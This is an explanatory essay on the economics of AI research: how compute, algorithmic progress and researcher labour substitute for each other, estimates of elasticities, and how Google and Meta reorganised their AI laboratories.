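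Returns to more computing power can run out quickly in research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each one per cent of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so another run might have plateaued at a different point.

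### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption behind effective compute, that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. They began with an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold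 gain in small models.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of notable 2023 models gives a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, the Chinchilla balance between model size and training text adds a factor of 3.7, and the improvements that help equally at every scale add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The same improvements give only about a 20-fold gain in a very small training run of 10^16 operations.

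A developer that had never scaled up would therefore have gained a factor of 20 from a decade of research. The remaining factor of about 170 required both the ideas and the large computers, so dividing it between them is arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling algorithmic efficiency alone leaves it at 100, doubling compute alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400.

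The speed of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, which activates only part of the model for each word. As their training compute grows, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, even though the design stays the same. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The two scale-dependent improvements still explained most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25 per cent either way. But they did not test better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times their total.

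It is harder to tell whether researchers also need large computers to find such ideas. Josephson argued that they do, because algorithms that look useless in small tests can bring gains of 10 to 50 times in large ones. A commenter objected that researchers first found the three largest advances he discussed, including the Transformer, in runs about ten million times smaller than frontier runs. If gains grow predictably with size, a careful team can measure them in small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it forecast some of GPT-4's results from runs a thousand times smaller. The objection weakens the claim about discovery, but a developer still needs the large run to get the gain. A laboratory's organisation also affects how well it chooses its small experiments, so the benefit of good organisation may grow with the number of chips available.

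### Whether the biggest spender keeps its lead

If the best algorithms need scale, the developer with the most chips should pull further ahead. *Meek Models* reaches the opposite conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on its training run, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold every year. They assume that loss follows the Chinchilla law and that both developers benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The meek developer's effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is:

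gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^−0.155 − (14^t × C₀)^−0.155]

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader spends $336 million on a run, and its advantage has fallen to 0.09.

The most disputed premise is that a small gap in loss means a small gap in capability. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three *Meek Models* authors, later showed that this depends on how capability is measured. Any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, converges in the long run, but measures that keep rising with the logarithm of compute, such as the ECI's underlying scale, do not. Under the same growth assumptions, a slope of 6.5 would put the leader another 8.3 ECI points ahead every year.

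Two users of the same models could reach different conclusions about how much the models have improved. If a model makes an error in one per cent of steps, and the errors are independent, it completes a 69-step task without error about half the time. Halving the error rate raises its accuracy per step only from 99 to 99.5 per cent, but doubles the length of task it can complete half the time, to 138 steps. A clerk who checks every step will hardly notice the difference, but an engineer who wants to hand over a whole project will. An insurer that needs claims settled to a fixed standard may soon find that a cheap model meets it. Further gains must then come from lower prices or from changes in how the insurer works.

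This example also shows a problem with the conversion from compute to capability. If errors per step fall in proportion to loss, halving them takes about 90 times the compute, which would only double the length of tasks a model can complete. But the ECI slope implies that ten times the compute multiplies that length by eight. Either loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to errors in long tasks, or much of the measured slope comes from better data and training methods that arrived along with the compute.

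The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms looks weak too. Citing work on scale-dependent progress, Cunningham and colleagues give growth rates of about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With those rates in the formula, the gap after ten years is 0.25 instead of 0.09. Leading developers may also keep their best discoveries secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that bounded measures still converge as long as developers share some progress, but convergence could take too long to matter much for a plan of several years.

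The Chinchilla law describes models that learn to predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, both of which leading developers now rely on heavily. The evidence from released models is mixed. In 2025, the gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens was closing quickly. But when they compared models by size, which is closer to comparing training budgets, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen.

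### Limits on further growth

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year, so they can keep outgrowing the industry by taking a larger share. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

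Money is the tightest limit on that supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost one per cent of the world's output, and it took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take share from others, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

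Shortages of electricity and building sites could limit growth sooner in some places. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and the company expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

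At the slope of 6.5, training compute that grows fourfold a year adds 9 ECI points annually. Threefold growth would add 7.1 points, and a flat budget, with compute growing only through better chips, would add 1.7. Algorithmic progress might also slow if compute grew more slowly, since the largest past gains needed ever larger runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their employers kept building larger computers. If compute stopped growing, laboratories would have more reason to look for ideas that work in small runs, and might recover some of the lost progress.

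## How far researchers and computing power can replace each other

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still hire researchers, or reorganise so that its existing researchers get more done. How much this helps depends on how far their work can replace experiments. A shortage of chips matters little if careful planning lets a researcher skip nine runs out of ten. But if nobody can trust an idea until a large run has confirmed it, better-organised researchers mostly add to the backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

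Most of the work estimating how easily labour can replace compute comes from a debate about whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress enormously without more hardware. A research director choosing between chips and reorganisation needs the same estimate.

### The production function and an example

Economists usually describe such a choice with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function:

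R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is researchers' labour and R is research effort. If we measure all three relative to today, each starts at 1, and the weight α is today's elasticity of research effort with respect to compute.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to chips, a cost-minimising laboratory will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, R = K^α × L^(1−α), in which the elasticities of R with respect to K and L stay the same however the mix changes.

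Suppose compute and labour have equal weights (α = 0.5), and a laboratory multiplies its labour by ten without adding any chips. With σ at 0.71, ρ is −0.4. Labour's term falls to 10^−0.4, or 0.40, while compute's term stays at 1. Their average is 0.70, so effort rises to 0.70^−2.5, or about 2.4 times its starting level. Adding more labour brings labour's term closer to zero but never below it, so effort can't exceed 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7 times its starting level.

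| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The gain from extra labour also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of leading developers' research spending, and they use 0.67 as its elasticity. If 0.67 is the weight on compute, ten times the labour multiplies effort by only 1.7, 2.1 or 3.2 at the three higher values of σ. A laboratory with highly substitutable inputs and this heavier weight on compute would gain no more than a Cobb–Douglas laboratory with equal weights.

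For small changes, σ hardly matters unless it is close to zero. With equal weights, 20 per cent more labour raises effort by 9.4 per cent at σ = 0.71 and by 9.8 per cent at σ = 2.58. σ becomes important as the mix of labour and compute shifts. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates imply that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, and its staff 2.3-fold. At those rates, compute spending per employee would rise almost tenfold in five years.

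### Estimates from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated these quantities from published research. They collected 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that classified images or located objects in them. They measured each model's contribution by how much it improved on the baseline models in papers of the time. To measure the ability of the team behind each model, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from their authors' track records. The network had to compress all the information about the authors into a single number, which served as the team's *human capital*.

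When Besiroglu and colleagues pooled the two tasks, one per cent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress, and one per cent more human capital went with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. At those rates, doubling a team's human capital would speed up progress by a little over 20 per cent, and doubling its compute would speed it up by 11 to 13 per cent. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1. Across all their models, the elasticities implied that a firm minimising its costs should spend 29 to 44 per cent of its research budget on computing.

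Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit and that citations measure scientific merit only roughly. Computer vision also had plenty of labelled data, which may have raised the return to compute.

Developers of language models, including Anthropic, now spend a larger share of their budgets on computing. This shift fits two explanations. Developers may have replaced labour with chips as computing became cheaper, which would make the two substitutes. Or each useful experiment may have grown so large that developers had to spend more on computing just to run the same number, which would make experiments and labour complements.

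### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for the leading developers. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although these date ranges allow for only 25.

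If a laboratory minimises its costs, the CES function implies:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. At σ = 1, the laboratory uses twice as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill per researcher doesn't change. At σ = 2.58, it uses six times as much, and the bill triples. At σ = 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and the bill falls by almost 30 per cent. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the four firms had responded to prices, after allowing for lasting differences between the firms. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

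They then changed the input. A run that counted as large in 2016 may reveal little about a model trained in 2024, so a laboratory needs bigger experiments as its models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, x is 1,000. Computing became cheaper over the decade, but final runs grew so fast that the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which implies that it was hard to replace with researchers. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero,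 extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Version | Observations | σ with compute as the input | σ with experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
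| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row addresses the possibility that better researchers earn more and use more chips, which would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate in the compute version drops below 1 when they calculate chip prices differently. From 2020 on, its standard error is 0.67, so the estimate can't rule out complements either.

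Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data. With those errors included, the 95 per cent ranges for their two main estimates are about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The ranges don't overlap, so the choice of input probably explains more of the gap between the estimates than noise does.

### Problems with the data

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include sales and office staff. OpenAI and Anthropic began selling products to millions of customers during the period and probably hired many people for that purpose. If this reduced researchers' share of employees, the later headcounts overstate the number of researchers by a larger factor than the earlier ones do.

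Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, the periods when each company reported its total spending on staff. For other years and firms, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, visa records and salary websites to estimate the pay of mid-level researchers. They assumed salary was always 40 per cent of total pay. If stock awards grew faster than salaries, they underestimated how much researchers' pay had risen.

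Research compute is the biggest problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at a ratio of one to three in 2024, so they set research compute at a third of training compute for every firm in every year. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same year suggests the reverse, with final runs taking less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over the decade, since a constant error would change only the constant in the equation. Nobody outside the firms knows whether it changed.

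The assumption weakens the experiments version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show the effect of changing it. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory variable and as part of the outcome. Once it cancels, the estimate of σ reflects only how headcount moved with prices. The regression explains 98 per cent of the variation, but this close fit is therefore partly a result of how the regression was set up.

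Whitfill and Wu offer one way to test which of the two versions is right. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The constructed data weaken this test as well, because a variable that forms part of the outcome will explain much of it, and so can change the estimate, whichever version is right.

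The compute version also ignores gains in algorithmic efficiency, which made the effective price of experiments fall faster than the rental price. If wages rose tenfold relative to chip prices and compute per researcher rose 380-fold, σ is 2.58. If algorithms also became ten times as efficient, effective compute per researcher rose 3,800-fold while its relative price fell 100-fold, and σ drops to about 1.8. The correction moves the estimate towards 1 but not below it.

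### Whether ideas need large experiments

The case for a compute bottleneck starts from the claim that machine learning is an experimental science, in which researchers have to test ideas to find out which ones work. They can learn to waste less computing power, but once they have removed the waste, progress depends on how many experiments their chips can run. Each new gain also takes more experiments than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument and then disputes it. It accepts that experiments are necessary but expects skilled labour to save most of the computing power they need, by designing them better, running them at smaller scale, stopping failures early and making the code faster. Nobody has published a measurement of how much waste is left to remove.

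Sceptics add that experiments must be large. A researcher at a leading laboratory has described long lists of promising ideas, some of which help small models but hurt large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats scale-dependent improvements, such as those Gundlach and colleagues measured, as a compute bottleneck. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the global supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago. If such experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

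But the number of trials may have held steady within each laboratory. A company that spends half a model's training budget on trials, each a thousandth the size of the final run, can afford 500 of them whether that budget is $1 million or $100 million. The historical record therefore doesn't settle how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

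Another argument that researchers and computing power are complements draws on estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI has cited an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Forethought reports a range of economic estimates equivalent to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and computing power have equal weights, that range would cap the speed of AI progress at 2 to 100 times today's, however much labour laboratories added. Forethought considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so it settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1. It bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

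There are also good reasons to distrust the factory estimates. They typically come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and a washing-machine factory can't learn much by building a washing machine at a thousandth of the size. They also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best, though that gain would come from staff quality rather than organisation.

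For a plan of several years, the time allowed for adjustment may matter most. Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that new workers at first share the existing machines, but firms later invent ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. In a laboratory, much of that adjustment would be organisational, so σ would depend partly on how well laboratories reorganise. An estimate based on year-to-year changes would then understate how far labour can eventually replace chips.

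### What strong complementarity implies about the past

Since 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet started the current boom in neural networks, the compute used in AI research has grown by a factor of more than ten million, and labour at the frontier by a factor of perhaps a thousand. A CES function with a low σ gives implausible results over changes that large. If compute and labour matter equally today and σ is 0.71, compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 1.5 per cent. That is hard to believe, because small academic teams were making major discoveries at the time.

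If labour and compute instead mattered equally in 2012, labour would now be so scarce that compute would have an elasticity of about 0.02. A laboratory minimising its costs would then spend about 2 per cent of its research budget on chips. In practice, developers spend more than half.

The objection is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less. If that number had stayed constant while labour grew tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work, the elasticity to experiments at σ = 0.71 would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.71, close to compute's share of current budgets. This match is weak evidence because the equal starting weights are arbitrary, but a version of complementarity is still consistent with the historical record.

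### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies, each with the same total amount of computing. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees and one week, and none of its staff is better than the median researcher at NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best, and 50 years.

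Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If so, they argue, AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp should be at least as large, and their best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why labour matters much more below the current level than above it. With equal weights, a 20-fold speed-up requires a σ above about 0.81, so the manufacturing figure would have to be wrong for AI research if their guess is right.

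NormalCorp has five times SlowCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. The thought experiment makes the second step larger because extra workers increasingly duplicate each other's work. If output rises with headcount to the power of 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, each step multiplies output by a little over three. The steps also differ because a week is an awkwardly short time for a research project, which makes SlowCorp look worse than it should.

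A more serious difference is that NormalCorp may have chosen its mix of staff and chips well. If so, a large cut to either could hurt much more than an equally large increase would help, just as a farmer who loses 99 per cent of the water loses most of the wheat, but gains little from 100 times the usual water. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the field has kept progressing while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), calls this a straw man, arguing that the supposed bottleneck is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow.

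Another critic pointed out that SlowCorp would suffer partly because today's research methods suit today's ratio of labour to compute. A company that had always worked with few people and many chips would have developed different methods and would do much better. The harm observed after a sudden change in the ratio is therefore partly due to being badly organised for it. AutomatedCorp would face the same difficulty, though it would have 50 years to adapt.

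The thought experiment can check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but it can't supply the missing estimate, because it derives one guess from another.

### Alternatives to a constant elasticity

The CES function treats its inputs symmetrically, so a low σ limits the gains from adding only compute or only labour. A model suggested on LessWrong drops this symmetry. In it, extra compute always speeds up research, but labour multiplies the result only up to a fixed ceiling, where the experiments are already designed as well as they can be. This would explain why extra compute has kept producing gains, while still allowing a hard limit on what people can add. It also implies that if a laboratory kept expanding both, more labour would eventually be worthless, which the model's proposer found a little wild.

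A later LessWrong post objects that a CES function covers a single period, while discoveries made this year change what the same chips and people can do next year. It proposes an equation of roughly this form:

new ideas per year = A^(−b) × (A^c × K)^k × (A^h × L)^m

A is the stock of ideas already found. The exponent b reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, c reflects how much existing ideas increase what a fixed stock of chips can do, and h reflects how much they help researchers. The exponent h matters most when the researchers are AI systems. The exponents k and m are the elasticities with respect to effective compute and labour. A CES function can replace the last two terms, so σ can still matter under this proposal.

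More efficient algorithms can ease a compute bottleneck over several years. If algorithms for experiments become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run 27 times as many experiments of a given capability after three years. A limit on experiments that looks low this year may therefore rise before the laboratory reaches it. But the gain disappears if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, because the final run uses the better algorithms too and becomes more capable. The laboratory would then have to stop enlarging its best model to benefit.

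### Which reorganisations would pay

A reorganisation can save researchers' time, for example by removing a layer of approval, or chip time, for example by stopping two teams from running the same experiment. In the CES function, saving researchers' time multiplies L and saving chip time multiplies K. Suppose each change makes its input 20 per cent more productive. With equal weights and today's mix of inputs, either change alone raises research effort by about 9 to 10 per cent, unless σ is close to zero.

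The results differ once one input becomes scarce. The table below starts from a laboratory whose labour has grown tenfold, perhaps because AI agents now do much of the work, while its experimental compute has stayed fixed.

| σ | Gain in effort if people are 20% more productive | Gain in effort if experiments are 20% more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% |
| 0.71 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
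| 2.58 | 16% | 4% |

If computing power is the bottleneck, a reorganisation that gets more out of each experiment helps most, and one that only frees researchers' time helps little. The order reverses if researchers can easily replace computing power, because the laboratory has plenty of researchers and they then do most of the useful work. A director who is unsure about σ takes less risk by reorganising how the laboratory chooses and runs experiments. In this example, that raises output by 4 to 20 per cent, while freeing researchers' time raises it by 0 to 16 per cent.

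If compute grows tenfold and labour stays fixed, the table's columns swap. At σ = 0.71, making people 20 per cent more productive would then raise effort by 14 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before the increase in compute. Because people and compute are complements, some reorganisations are more valuable to laboratories that are also buying computing power. Whether today's laboratories are short of people or of compute depends on whether compute is measured by its total amount or by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows. OpenAI's total compute has grown faster than its staff, but the number of near-frontier experiments it can run may not have.

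## What reorganising an AI laboratory changes

To get more from its existing people and chips, a laboratory can change who approves experiments, how it rations chips, how large its teams are and where they sit, and how many projects it runs at once. It can also merge or split groups. Any of these changes can raise output, but most can also lower it.

### How each change works

Approval rules affect how long researchers wait. Suppose an experiment takes two weeks to run and one week to approve. A researcher who needs each result before planning the next experiment can run about 17 a year, or 26 without the approval step. But if every chip is already busy, removing that step doesn't increase the total number of experiments the laboratory runs, and researchers wait for chips instead. A committee that sees every proposal can also notice when two teams plan the same test.

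Laboratories ration chips by price, by queue or by management decision. In a hypothetical laboratory with 100 chips and two projects, each project's output equals its promise multiplied by the square root of the number of chips it receives. The better project has a promise of 2 and the weaker one a promise of 1.

| Chips for the better project | Chips for the weaker project | Total output |
|---|---|---|
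| 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Dividing chips ideally between projects produces only about 5 per cent more output than dividing them evenly, while putting every chip on the wrong project cuts output by more than half. Managers who already judge projects fairly well therefore gain little from allocating chips better, but those backing the wrong project gain a great deal.

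In this example, complete focus on the better project still does slightly worse than an even split, because both projects have diminishing returns. Large training runs are different because each one needs thousands of chips at the same time, and nobody can assemble ten small models into one large one. Dropping side projects can make such a run possible sooner, but the laboratory loses whatever it would have learned from them.

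People in small teams spend less time keeping each other informed. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 contains 4,950. Working across time zones also slows each conversation. If an engineer in London sends a question to a colleague in California at noon, it arrives at four in the morning, and the answer may not come until the London working day is over. A problem that needs five such exchanges can take a week to solve instead of an afternoon.

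Merging two groups lets them pool chips and stop duplicating work, but it may leave the company with one approach instead of two. If each of two independent groups has a 30 per cent chance of finding a breakthrough, the chance that at least one finds it is 51 per cent. A merged group pursuing a single approach would need a chance above 51 per cent to do better.

### How Google centralised its AI research

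Google has tried most of these changes. At Google Brain, its research group in California, researchers chose their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits for chip time in an internal market where prices moved with demand, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Some researchers pooled their credits, or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. The market could move idle chip time to people who wanted it, but anyone with a large project first had to collect enough credits from others.

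DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a more top-down structure. Google announced in April 2023 that it was merging the two, citing the quickening pace of AI progress. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. A year later, Google's *Building for our AI future* credited the merger with helping to speed up development of its Gemini models, and said that Google would also merge infrastructure teams to allocate computing power better. Google then moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind as well. Google's *The AI opportunity* said this move was expected to improve feedback, speed up the release of new models and make *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training run, more efficient.

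These are the company's own judgements, and nobody can observe how Gemini would have fared with two separate laboratories. Google was also shifting money and chips to language models at the time, which would probably have sped up Gemini under either structure.

The merged laboratory kept a pool of chips for individual researchers, but the pool shrank whenever Google trained a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some researchers abandoned their work. He also said that people who wanted more chips tended to choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini. Dai wanted to work on visual reasoning after Gemini failed to tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google and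 left to found a company.

Another former DeepMind researcher, Ioannis Antonoglou, complained that Google gave too little computing power to post-training. He left in 2024 because he expected the next big advance to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That same year, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which relied on this method. If one estimate is right that the switch to reasoning was worth about as much as ten times the training compute, a laboratory that gave this work too few chips could have lost more than it would gain from years of simpler approvals.

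The Los Angeles Times article quotes mainly people who left, several of whom now run start-ups and have reason to praise independence. Google says it has a rigorous process for allocating chips to its top priorities. The three-month pause may also have been a good decision, if the chips did more for Gemini than they would have for the paused projects. But one account suggests the problem went beyond a shortage of chips. Anna Goldie, who left to co-found a company, said Google had offered her more computing power to stay. After raising $335 million, she obtained about as much outside Google and no longer had to ask "10 layers above me for permission".

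### The move to California and the Gemini 4 models

Authority over Gemini gradually moved to California. Semafor reported in June 2025 that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would become Google's chief AI architect and move from London to its Mountain View headquarters. Gemini briefly overtook its competitors that November, even though its researchers still worked on two continents, but then fell behind again. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April 2026 to move faster, according to *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. By August, Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it lagged behind rivals in coding and other areas.

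*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the formal change on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up running the laboratory and became its chairman. 9to5Google (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. The head of an important coding project also moved from Britain to California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that working across two continents had made decisions more complicated and frustrated staff in both places. The day after the announcement, Google told employees that some teams would leave DeepMind for the parent company.

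Several leading researchers left around the same time. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, went to start a company, and Kavukcuoglu was soon the only Gemini leader still at Google. But the reorganisation did not cause all the departures. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Noam Shazeer, another Gemini leader, had already gone to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. People also left because they were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race and saw a chance to get shares in rivals that were about to go public.

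Google's results improved within months. It released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November. One of them, Carbon, took first place on 28 October on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives it 59 points and the top score on four of the index's nine tests. Carbon was one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Three weeks later Google's next model, Neon, scored one point more than Carbon but ranked third because OpenAI and Anthropic had also released new models (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis, 2026).

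The timing makes it unlikely that the August announcement produced these models. The first Gemini 4 model appeared about eight weeks later, and a single large training run can take three months. Kavukcuoglu denied that any sudden change had made the laboratory good. In *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Developing Themselves*, an interview published in Arabic in late November, Morris quotes him as saying that his teams had chosen the right investments six or seven months earlier. That would be April or May, around the time of Brin's speech.

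An earlier, less formal reorganisation could still have helped. Kavukcuoglu had been gaining control of Gemini for a year, and he also helps to settle disputes over Google's scarce AI chips. But this gradual shift makes it hard to say when the change began, and accounts differ on whether he moved to California in 2025 or 2026. He has also given other explanations for the faster pace. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited AI systems that help to develop their successors, and said Brin had brought more focus. Google's parent company also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 in July, from $190 billion to about $205 billion, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

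The case is better evidence of how much harm disruption does. Google lost many senior researchers and changed its chain of command, yet it released models faster over the next four months, so any immediate damage was too small to stop the releases. The departures could still do harm later, because the autumn models probably relied on work by people who had since left.

### Meta's Superintelligence Labs

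Meta's reorganisation was more abrupt and involved far more hiring. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). He put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies, but had never run the training of a leading model. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI.

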